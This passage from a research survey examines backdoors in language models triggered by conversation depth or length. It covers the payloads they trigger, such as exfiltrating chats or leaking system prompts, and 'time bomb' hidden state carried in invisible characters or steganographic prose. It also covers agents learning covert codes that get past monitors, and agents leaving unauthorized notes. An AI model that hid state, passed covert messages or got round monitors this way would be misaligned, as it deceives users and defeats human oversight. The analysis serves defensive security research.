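
A more serious limit is that all the test conversations had two turns, so the harmful request came immediately after the reply with the word. A longer gap could also weaken this attack, as Tong and colleagues' Mistral model lost between a fifth and nearly half of its success at 5% poisoning when one more message came between the triggers. Lu and colleagues' ninth-turn trigger depends only on the number of turns, not on any earlier word.

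## Triggers set by the length or depth of a conversation

Some backdoors activate once a conversation is long enough, whatever its subject or wording. Any user who keeps chatting will eventually trigger such a backdoor, whereas a trigger word in the model's own reply appears only if the user asks a question that elicits it.

Each exchange in a conversation adds one turn, which increases the conversation's depth, and some number of tokens, which increases its length. Lu and colleagues built a backdoor that depends on depth, and Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, built one that depends on length. Turns and tokens normally increase together, so finding out which one a model is responding to takes careful testing.

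### The ninth turn

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned four open-weight models, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families, to behave normally for eight turns and produce the payload from the ninth turn onward. The trigger is the pattern of the chat template's markers, which is the same whatever the user is asking about. In the main experiment, the payload is a fixed sentence stating that the model is backdoored, which makes successes easy to count.

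The attack success rate averaged 98.10% over the four models, with a clean rate of 99.96%. On conversations from two other datasets, which differ in topic and style from the training data, the success rate averaged 91.73% and the clean rate 98.95%. Even this small drop in the clean rate matters, because the rate is measured per turn and there are eight turns before the payload is due on the ninth. If each has about a 1% chance of a misfire, the payload would appear too early in roughly 8% of conversations, compared with about 0.3% on data similar to the training data.

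Training the model to withhold the payload in the early turns is the difficult part. In one test with Qwen, Lu and colleagues removed the two parts of the training objective that deal with those turns, one rewarding normal answers and the other penalising the payload. The success rate stayed above 99%, but the clean rate fell to 5.61% because the model had not learned when to produce the payload.

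A more realistic version of the attack shortens the model's answers to a single sentence from the ninth turn onward. A user might well blame this on the long conversation, whereas a fixed sentence about being backdoored would immediately reveal the attack. When asked about an advertised flat, for example, the model mentions its size and the lack of stairs but leaves out the number of bedrooms. GPT-4 rated these late answers about 3 points lower out of 10 than a clean model's for three of the models, and 1.9 points lower for DeepSeek. Ratings for earlier turns fell by at most 0.4 points.

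Most conversations end before the ninth turn. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) analyses 4,000 real conversations with a customer-service agent. The median had three user turns and the 95th percentile was ten, so at least one in twenty reached the ninth turn. Averages can hide these longer conversations. In the shared ChatGPT conversations that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examines, the median number of replies followed by another user message is three per conversation, while the mean is 7.5.

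The customer-service study also shows how a reasonable test could miss the backdoor. Its simulated conversations were longer than real ones, with a median of six user turns, but the simulator stopped at eight. A quarter of them reached that limit and ended one turn before the payload would have appeared.

Lu and colleagues gave the DeepSeek model ninth-turn inputs with short, medium and long histories, and eighth-turn inputs with long histories, to separate the effect of depth from that of length.

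| Turn | Average tokens in the input | Payload appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth | 1,842 | 96.9% |
| Ninth | 2,975 | 98.6% |
| Ninth | 3,885 | 97.0% |
| Eighth | 3,842 | 0.2% |

The eighth-turn inputs were on average twice as long as the shortest ninth-turn inputs, but they almost never triggered the payload. This is good evidence that the DeepSeek model responds to depth. The other three models were not tested this way, so they may rely more on length.

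Changing the template gives a rougher idea of how the models recognise the turn. When Lu and colleagues replaced each model's usual role labels with plain "User:" and "Response:", the success rate was still 86% for Llama and at least 98% for the others, so the models evidently don't depend on one particular label. In conversations rewritten in a completely different format, the success rate averaged 4.6%. But the rewriting changed the labels, separators, message boundaries and token positions all at once, and any of these might have caused the drop.

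### How a model represents position

Token positions matter in a language model because of how it combines information from different tokens. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which do this through a calculation called attention. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To set how much token n influences token m, it multiplies m's query by n's key, number by number, and adds up the results to get a score. A higher score gives n's value more weight in the model's updated representation of m.

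This score does not depend on where the tokens are, so each pair of words gets the same score in "cat chases dog" as in "dog chases cat". Designers therefore add a positional encoding, which makes the scores also depend on position.

One approach is to give each place in the sequence its own list of numbers and add that list to whichever token is there. Many open-weight models instead use rotary position embedding. It treats the numbers in a query or key as pairs, and each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. The model then rotates each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For one pair, with a rotation of θ per position, the contribution to the score is

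|q| |k| cos(φ + (m − n)θ),

where |q| and |k| are the lengths of the two arrows and φ is the angle between them before rotation. As *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) explains, position enters the calculation only through the difference m − n.

Suppose θ is 10 degrees and two tokens are at positions 3 and 5. Their arrows turn by 30 and 50 degrees, a difference of 20. If both tokens move 40 places along, to positions 43 and 45, the arrows turn by 430 and 450 degrees, and the difference is still 20. If every position number doubles instead, the tokens are at 6 and 10, and the difference becomes 40 degrees. The scores depend on these differences, so they change when a text is stretched but not when the whole text is shifted.

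A model that uses only the relative distances between tokens can still detect how long its input is. In a chat model each token attends to itself and to earlier tokens, so the last token attends across a distance of up to 89 places in a 90-token input, compared with 49 in a 50-token input.

*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) reports that models with no positional encoding still learn where tokens are, and suggests that they do this by estimating how many earlier tokens are available at each point. A backdoor triggered by length could in principle use either distance or this estimate.

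### A trigger made of length

Wen and colleagues write L for the number of tokens in the input, including the template's markers, and τ for the length that the attacker chooses. They test three conditions:

- **Threshold:** the payload appears when L ≥ τ.
- **Band:** it appears when τ₁ ≤ L ≤ τ₂.
- **Exact:** it appears only when L = τ.

The basic experiments use single inputs rather than conversations. A model sorts news articles into four topics, and the payload makes it choose "World" whatever the article is about. The attacker contributes some of the training data but doesn't control the training, and is therefore weaker than the attacker in the ninth-turn study. The poisoned examples are coherent texts of the trigger length with the wrong label.

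The attack had a 100% success rate on Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini under all three conditions. On Gemma-3-4B, the rate was 96.9% with an exact length and 99.5% with a threshold. The attack also worked on Gemma models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, so it doesn't seem to require a particular model size.

With only 90 poisoned examples, the success rate averaged 91.43%. An unpoisoned model chooses "World" for about 25% of the test articles anyway, so the backdoor changed the answer for roughly 89% of the rest.

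The training data can also contain normal examples that happen to meet the condition. Wen and colleagues added some of these, with correct labels, and measured the success rate again.

| Condition | 20 normal examples | 50 normal examples | 100 normal examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 97% | 97% | 78% |
| Band | 98% | 96% | 87% |
| Threshold | 98% | 96% | 95% |

The threshold trigger held up best, but a hundred examples is a mild test. In a dataset of ordinary chats, almost every conversation would pass a low threshold, and nearly all of them would end normally. An attacker's 90 examples would be outnumbered by thousands that train the model to do the opposite. Fewer ordinary chats would counteract a trigger set at a high threshold or an unusual exact length.

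The learned boundary is also imprecise. In another experiment, the backdoor was meant to make the model reveal its system prompt once the input reached 64 tokens. The model did so in 15% of cases at 60 tokens, 55% at 63, 75% at 65 and 100% at 67. The leaked prompts were new to the model, and it could also copy prompts made of random characters, so it had learned to reveal whatever system prompt was present.

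Work on a different counting task suggests why the boundary isn't sharp. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a smooth curve, so neighbouring counts have similar representations. Simple classifiers trained to read the count from an early layer were typically off by about five characters. The features that track the count also cover wider ranges as it grows, so a high count may be harder to determine exactly than a low one.

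An attacker can sharpen the boundary by adding training examples of normal behaviour just outside it, though this somewhat lowers the success rate inside. This matters most when the trigger combines length with a word. Wen and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only if a long input began with the token "cf", but at first the token alone sometimes triggered the misbehaviour. Extra examples near the boundary fixed this, much as examples containing only part of the trigger do for triggers spread over several messages. Lu and colleagues used the same token in a trigger that also required a late turn, and reached success rates of 96% to 99%.

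### What the length-triggered model responds to

Wen and colleagues then tried to find out what their Gemma classifier was measuring. Its trigger was a threshold of 90 tokens. They took articles of 30 to 60 tokens, too short to activate it, and changed the position numbers but not the words.

Adding 40 or 80 to every position number made no difference. In both cases the model labelled 24.2% of the articles "World", which is the share that belongs under that label. Doubling the position numbers, which also doubled the distances between tokens, raised the figure to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%.

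The result of the uniform shift in position numbers was almost certain in advance. Rotary encoding is hardly affected by such a shift, so the model's behaviour should barely change whether or not it has a backdoor. The result rules out a trigger based on absolute position numbers mainly because the model has no access to them.

The stretching test is much more informative, and its results fit the distance explanation well. The greatest distance between two tokens in a real 90-token input is 89. With distances doubled, an article needs 46 tokens to reach that, so only some of the articles should cross the threshold. With distances tripled, it needs 31, so practically all of them should. Stretching didn't change the number of tokens, so the model didn't need more available tokens to activate the backdoor.

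The count may still play a part in normal use. A further test could take articles of more than 90 tokens and compress their distances to below 89. If the backdoor then stopped working, large distances would be necessary as well as sufficient. The results also lack a comparison with an unpoisoned classifier under the same stretching. The training data did not include neighbouring words two or three places apart, so an unpoisoned model might also start to favour one label.

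Wen and colleagues also tested whether padding could trigger the backdoor. They added 50 dummy tokens before or after a 50-token article and blocked attention to these tokens. The model chose "World" in 26.7% of cases with or without the padding, compared with 100% for real 100-token articles. The backdoor therefore responds to the tokens the model attends to, regardless of the size of the stored input.

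The last test was for length information inside the model. A transformer processes its input through a series of layers, and a probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from the numbers at one layer. The probes had to distinguish inputs of at least 90 tokens from inputs of at most 65. Their score, the AUC, is the chance that a probe ranks a random long input above a random short one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

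The early layers of both the clean and the backdoored model contained clear information about length. In the clean model this information faded as later layers computed the article's topic, and the AUC fell to 0.90 by layer 34, while in the backdoored model it was 1.0 at every layer. *LARFT* (2026), which studies how models follow instructions about length, likewise finds that the length of the current context is a basic feature in the early layers. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have kept an existing length signal available until the model produced its answer, and did not have to create one.

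A drop from 1.0 to 0.90 is modest, though, and the probes' task was easy because the experiment left out inputs of 66 to 89 tokens. A probe can also detect information the model never uses. Gurnee and colleagues went beyond probing in their line-breaking study by replacing the model's internal character count with a different one, which changed where the model broke the line. A similar replacement in the backdoored classifier would show whether the signal in the late layers produces the payload.

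### Activation by an ordinary conversation

In the experiment most relevant to temporal backdoors, a simulated user chats normally with a backdoored model over several turns, and no attacker is present when the payload appears. Once the conversation is long enough, the model is meant to request a tool call that emails the conversation to the attacker. Wen and colleagues call this a "time bomb", but its only state is the length of the running conversation, and the model's replies contain no hidden information.

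| Tokens in the conversation | Trials | Attempted the email | Email contained the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 500 to 700 | 46 | 37% | 37% |
| 700 or more | 32 | 78% | 75% |

The backdoor clearly becomes more active as the conversation grows, but it is less reliable than the near-perfect classification results suggest. The group with the longest conversations had only 32 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 87%. The check for a successful leak compared only the first 30 tokens of the email with the conversation, so it doesn't show that the model could copy a long history in full. The software around the model also affects whether an email is sent, since it might ask the user to confirm it.

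Seven hundred tokens is also a short conversation. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded people using 20 language models for everyday tasks. Most of those conversations contained 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, and a typical reply had about 561. With replies of that length, the context would pass 700 tokens during the second or third turn. The backdoor would be dormant only briefly, and a tester who tried a few normal exchanges would probably see it activate.

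An attacker who wanted a longer delay would need a threshold of several thousand tokens. If counts become less precise as they grow, the boundary might be much wider than the few tokens seen around 64. This would matter for a trigger that requires an exact length, but an attacker using a threshold of 5,000 tokens loses little if the payload sometimes appears at 4,800.

### Turn structure or relative distance

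The two studies seem to disagree. In one, doubling the number of tokens doesn't activate the backdoor unless the conversation is at the trigger turn. In the other, which has no turns, length alone activates it.

The difference in training explains this. Lu and colleagues taught their models to answer normally in every early turn, however long the conversation was, so only depth reliably predicted the payload. The news classifier saw one article at a time, so the turn never varied and length was the only useful clue. Each model learned the feature that separated its poisoned examples from its normal ones, so there is no reason to expect a general preference for turns or for tokens.

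Length and depth may not be entirely separate signals inside a model. The model probably recognises the ninth turn from the positions of the template's markers as well as the markers themselves, and the test that rewrote the template disturbed both. Nobody has yet stretched the relative distances in a model with a turn-based trigger. If doing so made the payload appear at the sixth or seventh turn instead of the ninth, the model would be using distance to estimate depth.

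It is also unclear whether the email-sending model learned to respond to the depth of a conversation, its length or some mixture. All the tests that changed position numbers used the news classifier, whose threshold of 90 tokens is less than a fifth of the length of a typical reply in Jin and colleagues' data. In the growing conversations, turns and tokens increased together, and the results are grouped only by tokens. A test with the same number of tokens spread over two turns in some conversations and eight in others would help to settle the question.

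*The Model Plants the Trigger* criticises both attacks for depending on fixed features of the input, such as structural tags or a strict length threshold. Both do, although the length threshold turned out to be far from strict. A developer can change these features by using another template or shortening the history. But the attacker doesn't have to be present or persuade the user to type anything, because the application adds the tags and the conversation gets longer as it continues.

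## Hidden state carried in the model's own outputs

A trigger that depends on the running conversation loses its state when the session ends, but the implicit memory that Salem and colleagues describe can outlast the session because people keep the model's replies and include them in later prompts.

The model carries hidden state forward in a repeating cycle. It encodes a state in its reply, alongside the ordinary answer. Later, a person or a piece of software puts that reply into a new input, which is called reingestion. The model decodes the state from this input, updates it with whatever the new input adds, and encodes the result in its next reply.

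The simplest example is a counter, which Salem and colleagues made by telling a model to add one invisible character to every reply and to copy any such characters it found in the input. A second version added a character only when the input mentioned profit. Early versions of GPT-4 had trouble tracking several things at once in the hidden record. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did much better.

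### How old replies come back

Salem and colleagues point to email assistants in Outlook and Gmail as a source of reingestion, as well as programmers who paste in old code. A request for help with a reply may include a whole thread that the assistant partly wrote. Customer-support software can also send the model its earlier answers on a ticket when the customer writes again.

Retrieval can return hidden state to the model without a user pasting anything. Many companies connect a model to a search system that finds relevant documents and adds them to the context. If one of those documents is an old reply from the model, its hidden state enters the context with it, and the person asking the question may never see the document.

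The state is therefore tied to the document rather than to the user. If one employee mentions a lawsuit while editing a shared plan and another mentions a layoff a week later, the plan will record both. A new document starts with an empty state. The record has no effect unless a model with the same backdoor reads it, so the file is harmless in a different company's assistant.

A model often gets back only part of its earlier output. In the time bomb that Salem and colleagues built, the record comes at the start of the reply, so a user who copies only a later paragraph omits it. Retyping or printing the text would also remove any invisible characters.

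### Why the state can only grow

State hidden in a model's outputs is append-only because users don't always bring back the latest copy. If a model removes a mark from a file on Tuesday and the user pastes in Monday's version on Wednesday, the mark is back, so a mark shows only that the event it records happened at some point.

For the counter, three marks should mean at least three earlier interactions, provided the input contains only one earlier copy. There may have been more interactions, on copies that nobody returned to the model. Suppose the first reply has one mark, and the user requests two separate revisions of it, each of which comes back with two marks. If the user pastes both revisions into a fourth request, a model that copies every mark and adds one will write five marks, although there have been only four interactions. An email thread that quotes several earlier replies could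 inflate the count in the same way.

A set of events avoids this problem, because recording the same event twice changes nothing.

### The time bomb as a state machine

The eight signs of financial distress that the time bomb tracks are:

1. a net loss
2. a cash-flow deficit
3. a supplier that refuses to deliver
4. a cut in the company's credit line
5. a breach of loan terms
6. a tax lien, which is a government claim on the company's property
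7. a court judgment against the company
8. missed wages

Each sign has one bit in the state, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible states. The signs are concepts rather than fixed words, and the model has to recognise them however the user describes them. Let v(x) be the eight bits for the signs in the current input x. The update rule is

s′ = s OR v(x),

where OR works on each position separately and gives 1 if either bit is 1. The payload appears when s′ = 11111111. The model then recommends "Tutankhamoolah", a cryptocurrency that Salem and colleagues invented for the experiment.

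Suppose the owner of a furniture workshop uses the backdoored assistant to write a business plan. In her first message, she mentions a net loss and a cash-flow deficit. In the second session, she pastes in the plan and mentions the supplier, the credit line and the loan. In the third, she opens the first version of the plan by mistake and mentions a tax lien, a court judgment and missed wages. In the fourth, she pastes in the newest version and mentions the supplier, the credit line and the loan again.

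| Interaction | State in the pasted copy | Signs in the new message | State in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 11000000 | 11000000 |
| 2 | 11000000 | 00111000 | 11111000 |
| 3 | 11000000 (old copy) | 00000111 | 11000111 |
| 4 | 11000111 | 00111000 | 11111111 |

She has mentioned all eight signs by the end of the third session, but the payload doesn't appear because the old copy lacked three of them. It appears in the fourth session, after she repeats those three.

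If she had instead pasted the second and third versions together and asked the assistant to combine them, the rule would have given

11111000 OR 11000111 = 11111111

with no bad news in the new message at all. Whether a real model would merge two records correctly is unknown, since the published test inputs contain at most one earlier state each.

The example also assumes that the plan doesn't discuss her troubles, though in practice it often would. The model detects signs anywhere in the input, so a pasted plan that describes the net loss sets the first bit even if the hidden record is deleted. Deleting the record would then only partly reset the backdoor. The experiments avoid this overlap by pairing user queries with random states, so they test the hidden channel fairly but represent ordinary use less closely.

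With OR, a later mention can still set a bit if the model misses a sign, but a bit set by mistake stays set in every later copy, so a long chain of revisions will tend to activate the backdoor too early. Once all eight bits are set, they stay set, so anyone who pastes that reply into the same assistant should get the payload, including a colleague whose own business is doing well.

The attacker chooses how many signs to track and how broad each one is. Adding signs usually increases the number of interactions needed before the backdoor activates. Narrower signs catch fewer people the attacker has no interest in, but they turn up less often and may never all occur.

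### What each encoding can survive

An encoding has to hold enough bits, go unnoticed and survive any changes made to the text before it returns to the model. Salem and colleagues compare two families of encodings, and neither does well on all three requirements.

The first uses invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes some that print nothing and only control how letters join or which way the text runs. A model can write them easily, and eight of them hold the time bomb's whole state. A person reading the reply sees nothing unusual, but a simple program can find them at once. Deleting all non-printing characters erased the record completely, as did having another model paraphrase the text. Companies can't always delete these characters without side effects, because Persian spelling and many emoji depend on some of them.

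The second family hides the state in the writing itself, for example in punctuation or word choice. This is called linguistic steganography, and it has a long history outside backdoor research. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) count 148 methods and 60 countermeasures in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*. Such methods usually hold only a few bits per sentence, but they leave no suspicious character to search for. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography* that classical detection methods need a known sample of text with nothing hidden in it. Such a sample is hard to get for a particular answer to a particular question.

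Salem and colleagues tested a version that stores eight bits in the content of a reply, through the number of examples and two other features of those examples. They gave GPT-5.2 user questions along with the bits to hide, and collected 100 replies, which GPT-5.2 also judged. All three features were correct in 98% of the replies before paraphrasing and 95% afterwards, and cleaning made no difference.

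The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the paraphrasing model was instructed to keep the original meaning and key information, which include the number of examples in a reply and their topics. A tool that summarised the text would probably drop some of the examples and damage the record. The result still shows that a company can't rely on ordinary rewording to remove hidden state.

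Getting the model to write such a record without help is harder for an attacker. In the paraphrasing test, the researchers supplied the bits. In a test closer to a real time bomb, with the model prompted as in the main experiments, GPT-5.2 got all three features right in only 18% of cases. If each reply in a chain of four had that chance, all four would be right in about one chain in a thousand.

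Difficulty in working out the state can't explain most of these failures. With invisible characters, the same model recorded the signs in a fresh message exactly right about two-thirds of the time. The separate scores give a clue. The three features were correct in 23%, 23% and 20% of cases, and if they failed independently, all three would be correct in only

0.23 × 0.23 × 0.20 ≈ 1%

of cases. The actual figure of 18% means that the model usually got everything right or everything wrong. It may simply have ignored the scheme in most replies, which would be easier to fix with training than an inability to carry it out.

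Fine-tuning does seem able to make encodings in prose reliable. In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide 32-bit secrets from their context in natural-looking text, using a scheme that divides up the vocabulary. Each secret has four times as many bits as the time bomb needs. On new prompts, the secret came through correctly 87% of the time, and more than 97% of the time when the attacker took a majority vote over three replies. But the models were leaking information to an outsider, so they never had to read and update their own record. Paraphrasing should also remove a record kept in word choice more easily than one kept in content.

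### Whether such memory could arise without an attacker

Salem and colleagues also suggest that a future model might develop implicit memory on its own, which they call organic implicit memory. They don't claim that this happens in today's models. They reason that when a model's outputs keep returning as inputs, a compact record of earlier decisions could help it stay consistent and avoid repeating work, so a capable enough model might start to leave itself one.

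This explains why a model would leave itself information, but not why it would hide that information. A comment in a code file stores the information more reliably, and no one objects to it. Something else would have to cause the model to hide it, such as training that penalises visible notes.

There is some evidence that pressure of this kind changes how models write. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) reports that training pressure on a model's written reasoning can lead it to encode parts of that reasoning, and that the encoding extends to strings that did not appear in training. This falls short of a hidden record, since Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, class it as reasoning that is hard to read but not disguised as innocent text.

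Schulz and colleagues compared hiding values that a model is given with carrying out a step-by-step calculation inside a text that appears to be about something else. With reinforcement learning, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned to hide given values within about a hundred training steps. After 760 steps of training on the hidden calculation, it still got only 69% of the values right, where guessing would give 50%. When they trained several models on worked examples instead, learning the calculation took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as learning to hide given values, and some models never learned it.

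These results are reassuring about monitoring a model's reasoning, but less so about implicit memory. A time bomb updates its state once per reply. If a model can work out the new state before it begins to write, it only needs the easy skill of hiding a given value.

Models did learn the hidden calculation in a task with many arbitrary choices, where they tried different ways of packing items into a bag. GPT-5.5 learned it from instructions and examples alone and got the final answer right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer directly. Schulz and colleagues note that agents make many such choices in ordinary work, such as when naming variables. Code is therefore a convenient place for a hidden record, and it is also one of the outputs a model is most likely to see again.

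A later session can use a hidden record only if it can decode it, but a fresh session can't remember the code an earlier one used. Copies of the same model may get around this by defaulting to the same code. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked three models to hide short messages under general rules, such as converting the message to binary. The rules often didn't specify how the digits should appear in the text. The researchers could reconstruct the message from patterns the instructions hadn't specified, such as word lengths, in 28% of Gemini-3.5-Flash's texts, compared with 1% for Claude-Haiku-4.5 and 0.3% for GPT-5.4-mini.

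They then took 158 texts that used one of these patterns, nearly all written by Gemini, and asked each model to read the hidden message. The models knew the general rule but not the pattern. Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 one. So two sessions of one model can sometimes settle on the same code with no chance to agree on it first, although here both had instructions to use hidden messages.

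Gemini's reading was less exact than this suggests. When Tailor and colleagues changed one character of the hidden message in texts that Gemini had read correctly, it still gave the original message in 44 of 58 cases and the changed one in four. When they replaced the whole message, it gave the new one in 48 of 49 cases. Gemini may have been filling in a likely word from a partial reading. A time bomb's state often changes by a single bit, and a model that reads this way could miss the change. But a string of bits doesn't spell a familiar word, so the model would have less to guess from.

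Two agents can also develop a code through feedback. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) simulated a security incident in which one agent knew which of four network connections was malicious. It was told to keep this secret while it wrote summaries of a public report. A second agent read each summary and chose a connection to block, then learned only whether the choice was right. A monitor checked every summary. After 60 rounds, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents chose correctly 98.8% of the time, although nobody had given them a code and their weights never changed. With the related model Terra as the sender, accuracy was 96.2%, but with Luna it stayed near the 25% expected from guessing.

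The agents' code depended on the histories they kept in context. Without its history, the receiving agent was right only 26% of the time. Implicit memory has to work in a fresh session, so the code would have to come from training or from expectations that all copies of the model share. Dineen and colleagues found some shared expectations in a separate game with sentences about the weather, where fresh Sol agents tended to assign the four secret values in the same order, from clear skies to thunderstorms. When the sender followed that order, a receiver with no history identified every value.

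Paraphrasing disrupted the security agents' code much more than the record based on examples. When another agent reworded the final summaries, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%. But three new pairs that faced the rewording from the first round still reached 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%. A defence that breaks an existing code may fail against a code that develops while the defence is running.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the closest real case, in which agents without permission to communicate left notes in shared systems, usually as external memory. These notes were deliberate messages in a shared store rather than state hidden in ordinary replies.

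Salem and colleagues describe a more speculative way that models could acquire implicit memory, through training data. If attackers used implicit memory widely, a lot of text with hidden records could reach the web, and later models might learn the encoding from it. Such text would show a model what the records look like but give much weaker evidence of what they mean, and a model that only imitated the records would carry no useful state.

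Organic implicit memory seems most likely to arise if training rewards success over several sessions, feeds the model's own outputs back to it and penalises visible notes. Salem and colleagues recommend a similar controlled experiment, training simple models without memory on tasks that require passing information between interactions. The experiment would need to penalise visible notes, because otherwise a model could solve the task by leaving itself one.

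## Inducing a time bomb by prompting and by fine-tuning

An attacker can induce implicit memory rather than wait for it to arise on its own. Salem and colleagues did this in two ways, by writing instructions into a system prompt and by fine-tuning. They then measured how well each method made a model run the time bomb that tracks eight signs of financial distress.

### What each route requires

To induce a time bomb by prompting, the attacker needs to control only the system prompt. In it, the attacker describes the signs, the invisible encoding and the payload, gives a few worked examples, and tells the model to keep the record covertly while it does the user's task. The backdoor disappears when someone replaces the prompt.

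Hidden instructions can also come with a downloaded model. A chat template is a small program, often packaged in the same file as the model's weights. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered templates so that a trigger phrase in the user's message adds hidden instructions to the model's input. Across eighteen models, the trigger cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, and Hugging Face's automated scans missed the altered files. This attacker only has to publish a file, without changing the weights or running the application. The triggers were single phrases, so whether a template could implement a whole time bomb is an open question.

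An attacker who uses fine-tuning must control the training data or the weights that people download. Salem and colleagues consider both an attacker who poisons a closed model's training data and one who publishes a backdoored open model, but they test only the second.

Each fine-tuned model was trained on three-quarters of the time-bomb dataset, or at least 27,000 examples, mixed with about 41,000 ordinary ones, so roughly 40% of the training examples taught the backdoor. Someone who slips a few documents into another company's data couldn't count on a share close to that, and the experiments don't show how few examples would be enough.

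Closed models can learn this kind of encoding too. *Invisible Safety Threat* (2026) reports that fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 and three open models to read questions hidden in invisible characters and hide their answers the same way.

### Three tests

GPT-4o wrote 6,000 user queries, each mentioning some of the eight signs or none, and then checked the labels in a second pass. Salem and colleagues used these queries to test three abilities:

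1. **Setting bits.** The model gets a query with no earlier record and has to record the signs in it.
2. **Carrying bits forward.** The query comes with a random earlier state (30,000 inputs in all), and the model has to keep the old bits and add the new ones.
3. **Firing only when all bits are set.** The model should recommend the invented cryptocurrency if the state is full and otherwise answer normally.

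In the first two tests, an exact match requires all eight bits to be right. This is strict, since a model that gets each bit right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets all eight right only 78% of the time. For the third test, Salem and colleagues searched each reply for the coin's name.

They tested the prompted models on 999 cases, 333 for each ability, and the fine-tuned models on the quarter of the data left out of training. The table gives the range of results in each group.

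| Group | Bits set exactly | State carried exactly | Attack success rate | False activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no reasoning (3 models) | 12.9–26.4% | 26.7–31.2% | 75.4–100% | 13.2–29.4% |
| Prompted, reasoning (4 models, one at two settings) | 56.2–65.8% | 52.3–81.1% | 79.0–99.7% | 0–2.3% |
| Fine-tuned (6 models) | 77.8–82.4% | 88.6–90.8% | 90.1–98.4% | 1.3–1.9% |

Prompting a non-reasoning model produces a poor time bomb. GPT-4.1 recommended the coin every time the state was full, but also in 17% of the other cases. For GPT-4o, that false-trigger rate was 29.4%. Even at the lowest rate among the non-reasoning models, about one in eight users with an ordinary business question would be told about a cryptocurrency that doesn't exist, and someone would soon report it.

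The six fine-tuned models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. All of them carried the state more accurately than any prompted model. Salem and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning makes activation more reliable and selective, which is true compared with the models that didn't reason. But prompted GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning beat every fine-tuned model on both counts, with an attack success rate of 99.7% and no false activations.

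False activation rates near zero are also weak evidence about the hardest cases, where seven of the eight bits are set. Only 8 of the 256 possible states fit that description, so about ten of the 333 prompting cases with a random earlier state would have started that close to activation. A user whose business is in real trouble could spend weeks in such a state.

### What reasoning adds

The cleanest evidence comes from GPT-5.2, which Salem and colleagues ran with reasoning off and at two levels of effort.

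| Reasoning | Bits set exactly | State carried exactly | Attack success rate | False activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 26.4% | 31.2% | 75.4% | 13.2% |
| Medium | 65.5% | 78.7% | 99.7% | 0% |
| High | 65.8% | 81.1% | 99.1% | 0.2% |

Turning reasoning on made a large difference, but raising it from medium to high made almost none. With 333 cases per test, the gap between 78.7% and 81.1% could easily be chance.

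Salem and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model checks for each sign and updates the state before it starts its reply. This is plausible because the record comes first in the output, so a model without reasoning has to write it before writing anything about the user's problem.

GPT-4o's results suggest that recognising the signs is not the main difficulty. GPT-4o labelled the whole dataset as a separate task, which it could do in plain text. When it had to record the signs in invisible characters at the start of an answer, it matched its own labels only 12.9% of the time. Reasoning gives a model a similar chance to work out the state in words before converting it to invisible characters.

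Work on longer calculations supports the same conclusion. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to add up the numbers for several of the words. Without written reasoning, even very large models couldn't reliably handle more than about six words in one reply, while GPT-5 with reasoning handled more than 2,000. The comparison is loose, because a running sum depends on every earlier step, whereas a model can work out each of the time bomb's bits separately.

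The OpenAI interface hides the models' reasoning, so Salem and colleagues couldn't check their explanation there. They could have looked at gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model in the same experiment, which has readable reasoning and carried the state exactly in 74.5% of cases. If it listed the signs and the old bits before answering, and did worse when someone cut that part of its reasoning short, their explanation would be much better supported.

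All the prompted models came from OpenAI, and invisible characters don't work equally well with every company's models. In *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), Graves hid short instructions in trivia questions and counted how often five models followed them. Without a tool for running code, the rates ranged from 0.1% to 16.9%. With the tool and an explanation of the encoding, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions written in one set of invisible characters and almost none in another, while Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in the second set. These rates depend on both a model's ability to decode a message and its willingness to obey it, but they suggest an attacker would need to adapt the time bomb's prompt to the model.

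### Why small tuned models keep better records

Qwen3-0.6B carried the state exactly in 89.2% of cases, compared with 81.1% for GPT-5.2 at its best. Qwen3-0.6B is far less capable in general, but it was fine-tuned on thousands of examples of this task, while GPT-5.2 was prompted with a page of instructions and a few examples.

This is a common result for narrow tasks with a strict output format. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), a tuned model beat prompted frontier models by 15 to 20 percentage points at sorting documents into 51 subcategories. Most of the benefit of tuning came from keeping to the fixed scheme. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), models tuned to extract relationships from text did slightly better when the prompt left out the list of permitted labels, probably because they had already learned it in training. A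 time bomb fine-tuned into a model likewise needs no instructions in the prompt.

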